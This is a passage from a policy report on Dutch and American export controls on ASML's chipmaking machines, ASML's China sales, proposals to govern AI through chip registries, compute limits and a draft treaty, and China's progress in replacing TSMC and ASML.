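The last Dutch step changed which exports need a licence, as well as which government issues it. The American rule applied only to machines for making advanced chips, while the Dutch one applies to every export outside the EU, whatever the buyer makes, but leaves more to the minister's judgement. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that officials decide each application individually and that the measure "is not an export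 ban".

### The exemption of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, BIS introduced two new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. One applied to specified types of tools going to China, and the other to a wider range of tools going to particular companies on the Entity List. Both could cover a foreign tool merely because it contained a chip made with American equipment. BIS reasoned that nearly every chip fab uses some American tools, so suppliers should presume that any tool containing a chip was covered, which would include every ASML machine.

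The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then largely exempted 33 countries. Its *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and most other European allies, but not South Korea or Taiwan. A country not on the list could also avoid the rule on tools going to China by adopting equivalent controls. The listed countries didn't have to adopt such controls first. According to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), the listed countries' governments belong to multilateral export control arrangements and "have the authority to control key SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] items of concern."

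BIS was therefore trusting these governments to use that authority. Bits&Chips' *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown* reports that the Netherlands got its exemption only because Washington expected it to follow with rules of its own. The 2023 rule, by contrast, had kept ASML under American licensing until the Dutch government acted. In 2024 the exemption came first, but BIS had written the rule it could apply if an ally didn't act as expected.

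Despite the exemption, ASML needed an American licence to ship a machine in the NXT:1980i's class from a country outside BIS's group of closest partners to one of the listed Chinese companies.

The Dutch foreign ministry said it shared American concerns but that "Every country makes its own assessment" (The Edge Malaysia, 2024). ASML warned that it might lose DUV sales to particular Chinese fabs if Dutch officials reached the same conclusions about them as BIS (ASML, 2024). The American rule also added measuring equipment to the list of restricted technologies. Six weeks later, in January 2025, the Dutch government announced licence requirements for some measuring and inspection tools. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025), named after the trade minister, Reinette Klever, attributes the decision to growing security risks.

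### ASML's sales to China

ASML's quarterly results give China's share of its system sales, meaning machines without service:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 34% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 2023 | 8% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 2024 | 49% | 49% | 47% | 27% |

ASML's sales to China rose most sharply in 2023, between the January understanding and the September licence rule. They grew from roughly €0.4 billion in the first quarter to €2.4 billion in the third, while ASML's total system sales were about €5.3 billion in both quarters. According to Dylan's figures, China bought 26 percent of ASML's immersion machines in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024.

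Chinese companies had good reason to stockpile. They had known since March 2023 that controls were coming and since June which machines would need a licence. Another explanation is ASML's backlog. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October 2023 that most of that quarter's shipments to China filled orders from 2022 or earlier. ASML had lacked the capacity to deliver them until customers elsewhere postponed their machines. That shortage would also explain why China's share was so low at the start of 2023.

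The backlog and the stockpiling are compatible, because a Chinese chipmaker that had ordered a machine in 2022 would have been especially keen to get it before the rules changed. ASML chose to ship when it could.

The 2024 figures are harder to explain as a rush for the best machines, because ASML had told customers not to expect those after 2023. Most of the machines sold must have been ones that the first Dutch order didn't cover. China's share stayed near half until the third quarter, when the Netherlands extended its controls, and then fell. Even before the extension, a Chinese fab making older chips could buy an NXT:1980i without an American licence. Neither government could easily ensure that the machine would never help produce advanced chips. One commenter warned BIS that Chinese foundries might resell equipment to military producers. BIS replied that such transfers already required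 licences and that toolmakers usually had staff on site.

Outsiders can't check which models went to China. ASML doesn't break down each region's sales by machine type, and Reuters reported that the Dutch government has kept most of the company's Chinese sales out of public export data since September 2023. The controls made this growing trade harder for the public to follow.

### How far ASML cooperated

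ASML cooperated in the narrow sense of obeying the law. It applied for licences, stopped shipments when the Dutch government withdrew permission, and asked U.S. officials to clarify how their rules applied to its machines. It has repeatedly committed in public to complying with the law of every country where it operates.

ASML did not volunteer anything more. In January 2023, while the governments were finishing their talks, Wennink argued publicly that the controls would backfire, telling Bloomberg that if Chinese companies couldn't buy the machines, "they will develop them themselves". ASML also interpreted the coming rules narrowly. Its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) points out that the Dutch government had announced limits only on the "most advanced" immersion tools, and that customers making older chips could manage well with the others.

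In the autumn of 2023, ASML legally shipped machines to China that it knew the United States wanted to keep out of the country. When American officials complained, Wennink blamed the Dutch government, according to one of those officials. The government had indeed issued the licences, but Dutch officials were surprised by how many machines ASML sold.

Like TSMC before its 2020 Huawei deadline, ASML sold heavily until its own deadline and then stopped on time. A government planning a new limit on chipmaking equipment should therefore expect large shipments between the announcement and the deadline. For ASML's best immersion machines, this period lasted nearly ten months, from the March letter to the end of the licences.

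### Why the Netherlands went along

Dutch ministers said they acted for national security, and there is some evidence that they meant it. The cabinet had drawn up its strategic framework for chip exports by December 2022, before the understanding with Washington. Schreinemacher and Klever, who served in different governments, gave similar reasons. The first overlay threshold, 1.50 nm, appeared in the Dutch order several months before BIS adopted it, which suggests that Dutch and U.S. officials worked it out together.

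Although the Dutch shared American concerns, Dylan's interviews suggest that they would not have restricted immersion machines when they did without American pressure. One former U.S. official said the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to". The September 2024 extension is the clearest case of this pressure. Klever said technological advances had increased the risks, but the machines were older models, and her order copied a range that BIS had set the year before.

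Washington could also have used the foreign direct product rule against ASML from the start, a credible threat that one former official called a "pistol on the table". The former U.S. officials said they held back mainly because Biden wanted to preserve alliances, and partly because they worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. None cited fear of Dutch retaliation. These officials have an interest in how the policy looks, and several now think they should have pushed harder. But their recollections fit the sequence of events, since each new Dutch limit followed an American request or rule.

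The Netherlands still benefited from cooperating. ASML had most of 2023 to deliver its best immersion machines, the Dutch government regained control over the older ones, and the December 2024 exemption spared most of ASML's exports from American licensing. The Dutch may have bargained well by using ASML as leverage, but these benefits alone don't prove it.

Dylan doubts this. The two governments had agreed the timetable for the January understanding in advance, so the wait before the controls took effect was part of a joint plan, not a concession the Dutch won later. The extra shipments in the autumn of 2023 went beyond what Washington thought it had agreed to, and they ended soon after Washington complained. Even the October 2023 rule may have suited the Dutch government, because it could tell Beijing that the Americans had left it no choice.

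American pressure best explains why the Netherlands acted, and bargaining helps explain the form its controls took. The United States got limits on nearly every machine it asked about, though sometimes months later than it wanted. The Dutch government kept the legal power to approve or refuse each sale. That power was of limited use while the Biden administration was watching the results, but further American demands would still need a Dutch decision unless Washington was willing to override an ally.

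## Proposals to oversee AI through chip production, 2018–2026

The Huawei cut-off and the Dutch licence rules limited which foreign buyers could get advanced chips or the machines that make them. During the same years, researchers and campaigners proposed more ambitious controls that would use TSMC and ASML to count AI chips as they leave the factory and, in some plans, to limit what any owner, including an American one, could do with them. Most of the plans include little discussion of whether the two companies would cooperate.

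### An early argument for governing hardware

*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) was one of the first extended arguments for governing AI through its chips. Policy reports of the time usually mentioned computing power only as a reason for AI's recent progress. Hwang examined who designed and manufactured the chips, and concluded that hardware was "more centralized, more able to be monitored" than software or data. According to Hwang, TSMC held 59 percent of the foundry market in 2016, and GlobalFoundries was second with 11 percent. The argument has since become stronger, because TSMC's share has grown and GlobalFoundries has stopped developing advanced nodes.

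Hwang suggested familiar tools, such as export controls, industrial policy and technical standards. Hwang also warned that the opportunity to oversee AI through chips might not last, because researchers might learn to train AI with far less computation, and worries about access to chips would give them more reason to try. Researchers have since made training more efficient, but the leading developers have kept using more computation.

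### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* turned this idea into a general theory. Its 19 authors, several of them at OpenAI, compare the inputs to AI by four properties:

- **Detectability** is how easily an outsider can find the input.
- **Excludability** is how easily its holder can stop others from using it.
- **Quantifiability** is how easily someone can measure it.
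- **Supply chain concentration** is how few suppliers provide it.

| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' own judgments. Concentration matters most for TSMC and ASML, and it strengthens the other three properties. An inspector can start from the output of the few factories that make AI chips, but would have to search the world if there were hundreds.

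Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry of advanced AI chips. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a shared ledger, which auditors would use to find missing chips. Each chip would carry a unique physical identifier. The registry would need help from fabs, packaging and testing companies, and cloud providers. A company could try to evade it by making unregistered "ghost chips", but it would need a fab close to the state of the art, which is very hard to build.

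The paper's authors disagree about which of its proposals, if any, are desirable. They want governments to settle several questions before setting up a registry, including how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse it. Registry data would also attract spies, and a government with more control over compute could favour well-connected companies or suppress dissent. To limit these risks, the authors would exempt consumer hardware. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of advanced chips in 2022, so a registry would not have covered most of TSMC's advanced output. AI has since become a much larger part of TSMC's business.

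### Aguirre's limit on AI systems

*Keep the Future Human* proposes using chips to enforce two limits on AI systems. Aguirre wants governments to prohibit any system that takes more than 10²⁷ operations to train or runs at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so about 100,000 of them would reach the speed limit. Running at that speed, they would reach the training limit in about four months.

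The chips would help enforce this. A "governor", by default the chip's seller, could license a chip for a set amount of work, after which it would need new permission. Aguirre points out that phones already use similar security features and that Apple can lock a stolen device remotely.

Aguirre's *Compute accounting technical details*, a set of policy appendixes to the same essay, specifies who would have to comply. An executive order or an existing agency would impose the requirements within about a year. They would bind all makers of AI-relevant hardware "operating in the US or doing business with the USG" (the U.S. government). Any fast-connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote governor. Holders of the chips would report their total computation to a U.S. agency.

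TSMC operates in the United States, so the rule would cover it if a foundry counts as a hardware maker. But designers such as Nvidia would do most of the work, because the requirements concern the chip's features and the software that runs it. TSMC would mainly fabricate designs that included the new security circuits. ASML also has American factories but makes no AI chips, so only a very broad reading of the rule would include it.

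The first stage of Aguirre's plan relies on American jurisdiction, and he doesn't argue that foreign makers would cooperate. In a later stage, the United States, China and every other country with advanced chip factories would negotiate an agreement and require their own manufacturers to meet standards at least as strict as the American ones. TSMC's participation would then depend on Taiwan's government rather than on the company's willingness. The agreement would have to include both China and Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and the appendix doesn't explain how to reach one.

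The plan also begins with the U.S. government asking companies to voluntarily stop their largest training runs. The appendix leaves out Aguirre's earlier prediction, in *Close the Gates*, that most companies would comply.

### A treaty that covers the factories

A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. One article would put chip production under international monitoring. The proposal suggests starting with high-bandwidth memory, processor dies, and the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly, along with important inputs such as EUV machines. It predicts little effect on other products, since inspectors could distinguish AI chips from phone chips made on the same production line by the AI chips' large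 memory and circuits for multiplying matrices.

Only members of the treaty could buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give other countries a reason to join. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking machines would not. The drafters worry that a country might join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw, keeping factories that would last longer than any chips it had bought.

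ASML would therefore face stricter treatment than TSMC, and even a sale to TSMC would lack the presumption of approval. EUV machines may pose less danger than older equipment, because a country that left the treaty would probably lose ASML's technicians and spare parts. ASML could also gain from the treaty, because if China joined and the Dutch government lifted its own controls, the company could apply to sell China machines that it can't sell there now.

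If monitoring proved impossible, the drafters would consider banning all new AI chips. TSMC would then lose its fastest-growing business and still have to admit inspectors to check that its fabs weren't making AI chips.

| Plan | What it would ask of TSMC | What it would ask of ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Registry (Sastry and colleagues) | Identify AI chips and report their transfer | No specific duty, though its records could help auditors |
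| Limit on AI systems (Aguirre) | Make chips that meet U.S. security requirements | Probably nothing |
| Draft treaty (If Anyone Builds It) | Accept monitoring of production and sell only to members | Sell only to members, with no presumption of approval |

### One batch of chips through a registry

None of these plans follows a chip through every step, but together they suggest how a registry could work. Suppose TSMC starts a batch of 25 wafers for an American chip designer. Each wafer has room for 63 large processor dies, so the batch contains 1,575. The registry might receive these reports:

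| Step | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | TSMC | 25 wafers, the design and the customer |
| Die testing | TSMC | 1,050 working dies and 525 failures |
| Packaging | TSMC and the memory maker | 5,250 memory stacks used, 1,030 finished chips and 20 lost |
| Identification | TSMC | 1,030 serial numbers |
| Sale | The chip designer | 1,030 chips sold to a server maker |
| Server assembly | The server maker | 1,024 chips in 128 servers, and 6 spares |
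| Installation | The data centre's owner | The location of every server |
| Use | The data centre's owner | The total computation performed |

An auditor could then account for every die:

525 failed + 20 lost in packaging + 1,024 in servers + 6 spares = 1,575

The easiest way to cheat would be to report working dies as failed. If TSMC did this before packaging, a serial number added during packaging couldn't help trace them. The registry would need to identify dies earlier, perhaps by a "physically unclonable function", which uses tiny random differences between chips as a fingerprint. Sastry and colleagues say researchers still have to find a cheap way to identify chips without damaging them.

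After a chip is installed, a trusted server could check its location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

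The count would have to be very accurate. If the chips are as fast as H100s, this one batch would reach Aguirre's threshold for remote permission. A hundred batches, or 2,500 wafers, would reach his limit for a single AI system, and that is only about one in 6,000 of the wafers TSMC shipped in 2025.

Hiding the wafers wouldn't be enough to keep a cluster of that size secret, however, because it would also need about 525,000 memory stacks, the advanced packaging to attach them, and about 130 megawatts of power before cooling. TSMC, a memory maker and the data centre's owner would each have to hide their own part or fail to notice someone else's.

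Sastry and colleagues think fabs are unlikely to underreport their output. They suggest checking the reported figures by putting instruments on the manufacturing equipment and looking for undeclared purchases of materials. ASML could help even without a formal role in the registry. Its scanners expose each advanced wafer many times, so a secure record of those exposures would provide a check on TSMC's figures.

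A foundry could also do damage without hiding any chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes opening and altering thousands of finished chips one at a time as impractical, even for a government. It gives more weight to the risk that a government could insert a flaw during design, fabrication or packaging, which would then appear in every chip of a production run. The registry's users would have to trust TSMC to make the security circuits correctly as well as to count the chips.

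American rules already require TSMC to check some of its customers. A full registry would go much further by revealing how many wafers each customer ordered and how many chips worked. Its operators could reduce the risk of leaks by showing most users only totals, but auditors would still need the details.

### Denying a rival and overseeing a customer

Export controls are an imperfect precedent for these plans because they restrict different buyers. When the United States keeps AI chips from Chinese companies, it holds back competitors of TSMC's biggest customers and, while chips are scarce, leaves more chips for those customers. TSMC also benefits from the limits on chipmaking equipment, which have held back SMIC, a competing foundry. ASML has less to gain because the restricted Chinese fabs were its customers.

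Oversight of AI would apply to the American companies that buy most of TSMC's advanced chips. If AI processors made up 18 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, they brought in about $22 billion. A limit that halved those orders would cost TSMC $11 billion a year, as much as its Chinese business. TSMC replaced Huawei's orders in 2020, but it would struggle to replace these because a worldwide limit would hold back every AI company. Makers of phones and computers might use some of the freed capacity. ASML would be affected later, when TSMC needed fewer new fabs.

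The effect on sales depends on the type of limit. Aguirre would cap each AI system but let companies run as many smaller systems as they liked. Sastry and colleagues report estimates that 80 to 90 percent of AI computing already goes into running models. If that use kept growing, TSMC could sell more chips under the cap than it does now. But if customers are buying chips because they expect ever larger models, the cap could still reduce their orders.

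A registry by itself wouldn't limit sales and might increase them. Today's export controls apply to whole countries and companies because officials can't tell how a buyer will use a chip. If chips could verifiably report their location and use, governments might allow some sales that they now forbid. TSMC and Nvidia would then have a commercial reason to support monitoring, provided it replaced export controls rather than adding to them.

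Supporters of these plans can reply that the companies' preferences would matter little once the rules were binding. BIS imposed the Huawei rule in 2020 despite objections from the American chip industry, and TSMC obeyed it. TSMC's dependence on American tools and customers would give Washington the same leverage to enforce a rule on AI oversight. Washington could also regulate American data centres directly. If Nvidia's customers couldn't legally use more chips, TSMC would receive fewer orders whether or not it supported the policy.

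This reply is strong for a law that already exists. Passing one would be harder, because Nvidia, Google and other American companies would have far more at stake than they did over Huawei, and TSMC would probably support them in opposing it. The U.S. government would also find it hard to threaten TSMC with a complete cutoff, since American companies need its chips.

Outsiders would also find it much harder to check TSMC's compliance with a registry than with the 2020 requirement to stop shipping to Huawei. Someone could have discovered a violation of that requirement by taking apart a new Huawei phone, but a registry would depend on TSMC's own reports of how many dies had failed and what happened to them. TSMC's compliance in the Huawei case is good evidence that it would refuse a forbidden sale, but weaker evidence that it would report fully and promptly on its best customers.

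### How long the plans could work

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, assesses how close 20 monitoring and enforcement methods are to practical use. Governments can already restrict chipmaking equipment and monitor the construction of new fabs. A chip registry needs more engineering but no fundamental research. According to the study, companies are very unlikely to adopt a registry, or any other method that requires them to coordinate, unless the law makes them. The study doesn't examine which companies or governments would support each method, so its ratings can't show whether TSMC or ASML would cooperate.

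The controls inside the chip are much less advanced. Aguirre writes that today's AI chips already have the hardware needed for a first version. According to the study, the H100 does have useful security features, but Nvidia designed them to protect customers who share a cloud computer. They don't protect the chip from an owner who tampers with it, and the version the study describes can't be used to verify work spread across many chips. No one has built a working prototype of a secure on-chip meter.

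The study cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work had started in early 2026, the controls would have come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. The study forecasts that the concentration of chipmaking will stop being a reliable basis for these controls between about 2032 and 2036. In its pessimistic case, only the fastest development schedule would bring the controls into wide use before then.

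Those end dates are rough because they combine guesses about new chip factories and about how soon developers will be able to train advanced AI without large, easily detected clusters. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, though these models are small by the standards of the leading companies.

More efficient training would weaken the controls even if TSMC kept its lead. Aguirre cites image-recognition research in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in five years. A developer could then do the work of 100,000 H100s with about 1,000, roughly the output of the 25-wafer batch. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would need a registry that could detect ever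 smaller diversions. Sastry and colleagues argue, however, that the most capable systems would probably still need the most compute, so governments could continue to oversee the few companies able to build them.

Export controls could also shorten the useful life of a registry built around TSMC, which would miss any advanced chips that China made with its own machines. The study cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls lead a rival country to develop its own technology sooner, while loose ones let it keep buying through intermediaries. The registry's useful life depends heavily on how quickly China can replace TSMC and ASML.

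## China's efforts to replace TSMC and ASML, 2020–2026

So far, ASML has been much harder for China to replace than TSMC. Chinese companies can now make AI chips without TSMC, but the chips are fewer and weaker, and the companies make them mostly on ASML's machines. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. China has a prototype EUV machine, but as of December 2025 it had not produced a working chip.

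### SMIC's chips without EUV

When Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, SMIC was the only Chinese foundry that might replace it. SMIC had immersion DUV machines but no EUV machines. Its co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, had worked at TSMC and Samsung. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, credits Liang and the engineers who followed him with turning SMIC into a global player.

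SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022, but few people outside the industry noticed until Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023. SMIC made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, with its second 7 nm process, N+2. The United States had issued rules in October 2022 to stop Chinese production of processors at 16 nm or below.

SMIC gets these results through multiple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, used microscope images to work out how its newest process, N+3, forms fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through a transistor. The DUV machine prints lines 128 nm apart, which is well within its range. The fab coats both sides of each line and removes the line itself, leaving two thinner lines in its place. It then repeats the trick:

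128 nm / 4 = 32 nm

SMIC's N+3 process first appeared in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process from 2020, but TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds that it falls well short of commercial 5 nm processes. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a TSMC process with roughly twice the density.

The Kirin 9030 also wastes power. On one standard test, Apple's low-power core is 20 percent faster than Huawei's best core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of that gap to Huawei's designs, so the gap overstates how far behind SMIC's manufacturing is.

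### Wafers, yields and costs

SMIC doesn't publish its capacity at 7 nm and below. According to The Decoder, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected in September 2025 that this capacity would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and 80,000 by 2027.

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, approached the question through the machines. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, and about 90 of them went to China. Each can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and the most critical ones take several exposures. Allowing 100 exposures per wafer gives:

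90 × 2.4 million / 100 ≈ 2.2 million wafers a year

That figure, from a single year's purchases, is more than twice the 960,000 wafers a year that SemiAnalysis projected for 2027. It is an upper limit, because no machine runs without a break and many of these machines make memory or older chips. Still, other shortages probably matter more to SMIC than its supply of lithography machines.

Low yield is one of SMIC's problems. The company keeps its figures secret, but the American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that its 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 percent of the chips it produces work. American Affairs, a policy journal, reports that SMIC has come under pressure to push ASML's machines past their intended limits to make Huawei's designs, with low and uneven yields. A Huawei AI chip also takes longer to make, about eight months from blank wafer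 to finished package compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware.

Huawei has adapted by designing chips with smaller dies. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm² each. If we assume that SMIC's process leaves 0.3 defects per cm², several times more than in the TSMC examples, the same formula gives a yield of 14 percent for the larger die and 30 percent for the smaller one.

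SMIC's chips are still in demand. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the wafer shortage as a more immediate problem for Chinese chip designers than the quality of their designs. Across all its fabs, SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026).

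### Huawei's AI chip output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's output rises from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. The 2026 estimate for Huawei starts from the supply of memory, because each version of the Ascend uses a particular kind, and the supply of that kind limits how many chips Huawei can finish.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated 2026 output |
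|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old stocks from Samsung and high-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Adjusted for speed, these Huawei chips are equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore 3.8 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range.

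Huawei's own plans imply a lower estimate. People familiar with them said the company would produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Each chip contains two dies, so this is enough for up to 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch's figure. The die total also includes existing stock, some of which Huawei had obtained from TSMC.

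Even a small share of the world's AI chips may matter for oversight. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch's estimate are each about half as fast as an H100, so together they equal roughly 535,000 H100s. Aguirre's proposed limit for a single AI system is about 100,000 H100s. Huawei could therefore supply several systems of that size in a year with chips that would not be in a registry at TSMC.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China can compete with fewer chips than the United States if it concentrates enough of them in one laboratory. CSIS expects this approach to fail once training a leading model takes millions of chips.

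### Where memory is the limit

Huawei's most immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. In December 2024, the United States restricted sales of this memory to China, which had bought it from South Korean companies. The following September, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) identified it as the bottleneck. According to The Decoder, they expected CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, to produce two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch later made a similar estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

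By a rough calculation, wafers are less of a constraint for Huawei. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm², of which 43 would work at a 30 percent yield. Making 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 50,000 wafers, or a little over 4,000 a month, which is less than a tenth of SMIC's projected capacity. Halving the yield would double the number of wafers needed and still leave most of the capacity for other products. Smaller designers may find wafers harder to get because Huawei is SMIC's favoured customer.

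Huawei is trying to stretch its supply of high-bandwidth memory by saving it for the 950DT, a chip better suited to producing a model's answers. The 950PR, which uses slower memory, handles the stage in which a model reads a user's request. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data.

The memory shortage should ease as CXMT expands. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's domestic supply provides, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei, up from nearly three times. Multiplied together, these gaps mean Huawei would still produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia if it relied on Chinese memory. By then, weak processors would hold Huawei back almost as much as scarce memory. SMIC can't make much denser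 processors without EUV, so lithography would matter more as the memory shortage eased.

Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking layers of circuits on top of one another, but the first Ascend chip to use the method isn't due until 2030. It has moved up some other plans, though an earlier launch doesn't by itself provide more memory. The Ascend 960DT is now due in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

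### Chinese DUV machines

China's oldest lithography company, SMEE, was founded in 2002 to make DUV machines. It has sold very few for printing chips, and its main success has been in machines for packaging them. Yuliangsheng, a newer company with links to Huawei, has moved faster. By September 2025, SMIC was reportedly testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine, which is designed for 28 nm chips.

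In July 2026, Reuters reported that China had begun mass-producing immersion machines under a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna. Planned output is about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares this with about 130 a year at ASML. In 2024, China bought more than four times as many immersion machines from ASML as it plans to build in 2027.

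China's lithography machines also have to work in a busy fab. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had checked the machines but no manufacturer had dared to use them. SMIC can improve a machine only by running real wafers through it, and it loses output whenever the Chinese machine performs worse than an ASML one. SMIC can still import ASML's older NXT:1980 models under Dutch licence, though the MATCH Act, a U.S. bill, would end those imports.

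### A light source, a machine and volume production

News reports on Chinese EUV often confuse three achievements. The easiest is building a source of EUV light. A working machine must also guide that light through its mirrors and print a usable pattern. Volume production requires many such machines to print good chips day after day at an acceptable cost. ASML shipped prototype EUV machines in 2006, but its customers didn't sell chips made with EUV until 2019.

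Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled an EUV light source in October 2026. The company claims that 90 percent of the parts are Chinese and that it could reach mass production in three to five years. The source produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). In 2018, ASML's machines processed 140 wafers an hour with 246 watts. If speed were proportional to power, 15 watts would be enough for about nine wafers an hour.

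In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviews two South Korean professors who doubt that Chinese announcements of EUV progress mean much for production. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University says a South Korean company could truthfully announce that it had made EUV light and printed a pattern, because one has already done so for inspection equipment. He thinks the Chinese announcements may be meant to persuade Western governments that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points out that state-funded researchers need results to show.

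Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team including former ASML engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in a secret Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor. By December it was generating EUV light but had produced no working chips, mainly because the team had struggled to obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss. It uses parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon, so building another would require either more foreign parts or Chinese replacements.

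The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Although these sources were few and unnamed, they were specific about what the machine can't do. Earlier reports deserve less weight. CSIS, for example, repeated claims that Huawei was aiming for 5 nm production with its own EUV machines by 2026, which hasn't happened.

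The main forecasts also use different finishing lines:

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production of machines in 2028–2031 | Unlikely within a decade |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7 nm chip production in 2032–2038 | Large-scale 5 nm chip production in 2037–2044 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project, December 2025 | – | First working chips around 2030 |

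AI Futures Project based its dates on ASML's history. In one version, it compared the Shenzhen prototype with the test machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. Adding that interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. In another version, it added the 23 years between EUV LLC's founding in 1997 and 2020 to possible starting dates for China's effort.

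ASML's history alone is a weak basis for forecasting China's progress. Chinese engineers already know that tin droplets work as a source of EUV light, and they can skip ASML's failed experiments. They also have generous state funding, former ASML staff and AI tools that ASML lacked when it developed EUV. But ASML could buy from the world's best suppliers and test its machines at the leading fabs, while China has barely begun to develop some of what it needs, such as EUV photoresist. Even if the Shenzhen team prints its first chip in 2030, it could still be years from supplying SMIC with reliable machines.

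China may also find a different route. Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on a light source that uses a particle accelerator, much as xLight is doing in the United States. James reports that the Tsinghua work is still academic research.

### Do controls speed up substitution?

ASML has long argued, as Peter Wennink did in January 2023, that export controls encourage China to build its own machines. *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, describes a European version of this argument, in which easing the controls could let ASML sell more in China and face less pressure from state-backed Chinese rivals.

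Chinese chipmakers had been reluctant to buy local machines while they could get better foreign ones, and the export controls of 2022 took away that choice. Chinese makers of simpler equipment, such as etching, deposition and cleaning tools, have sold far more since the controls began. The memory maker YMTC bought about half of its tools from American companies before the controls, and is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce.

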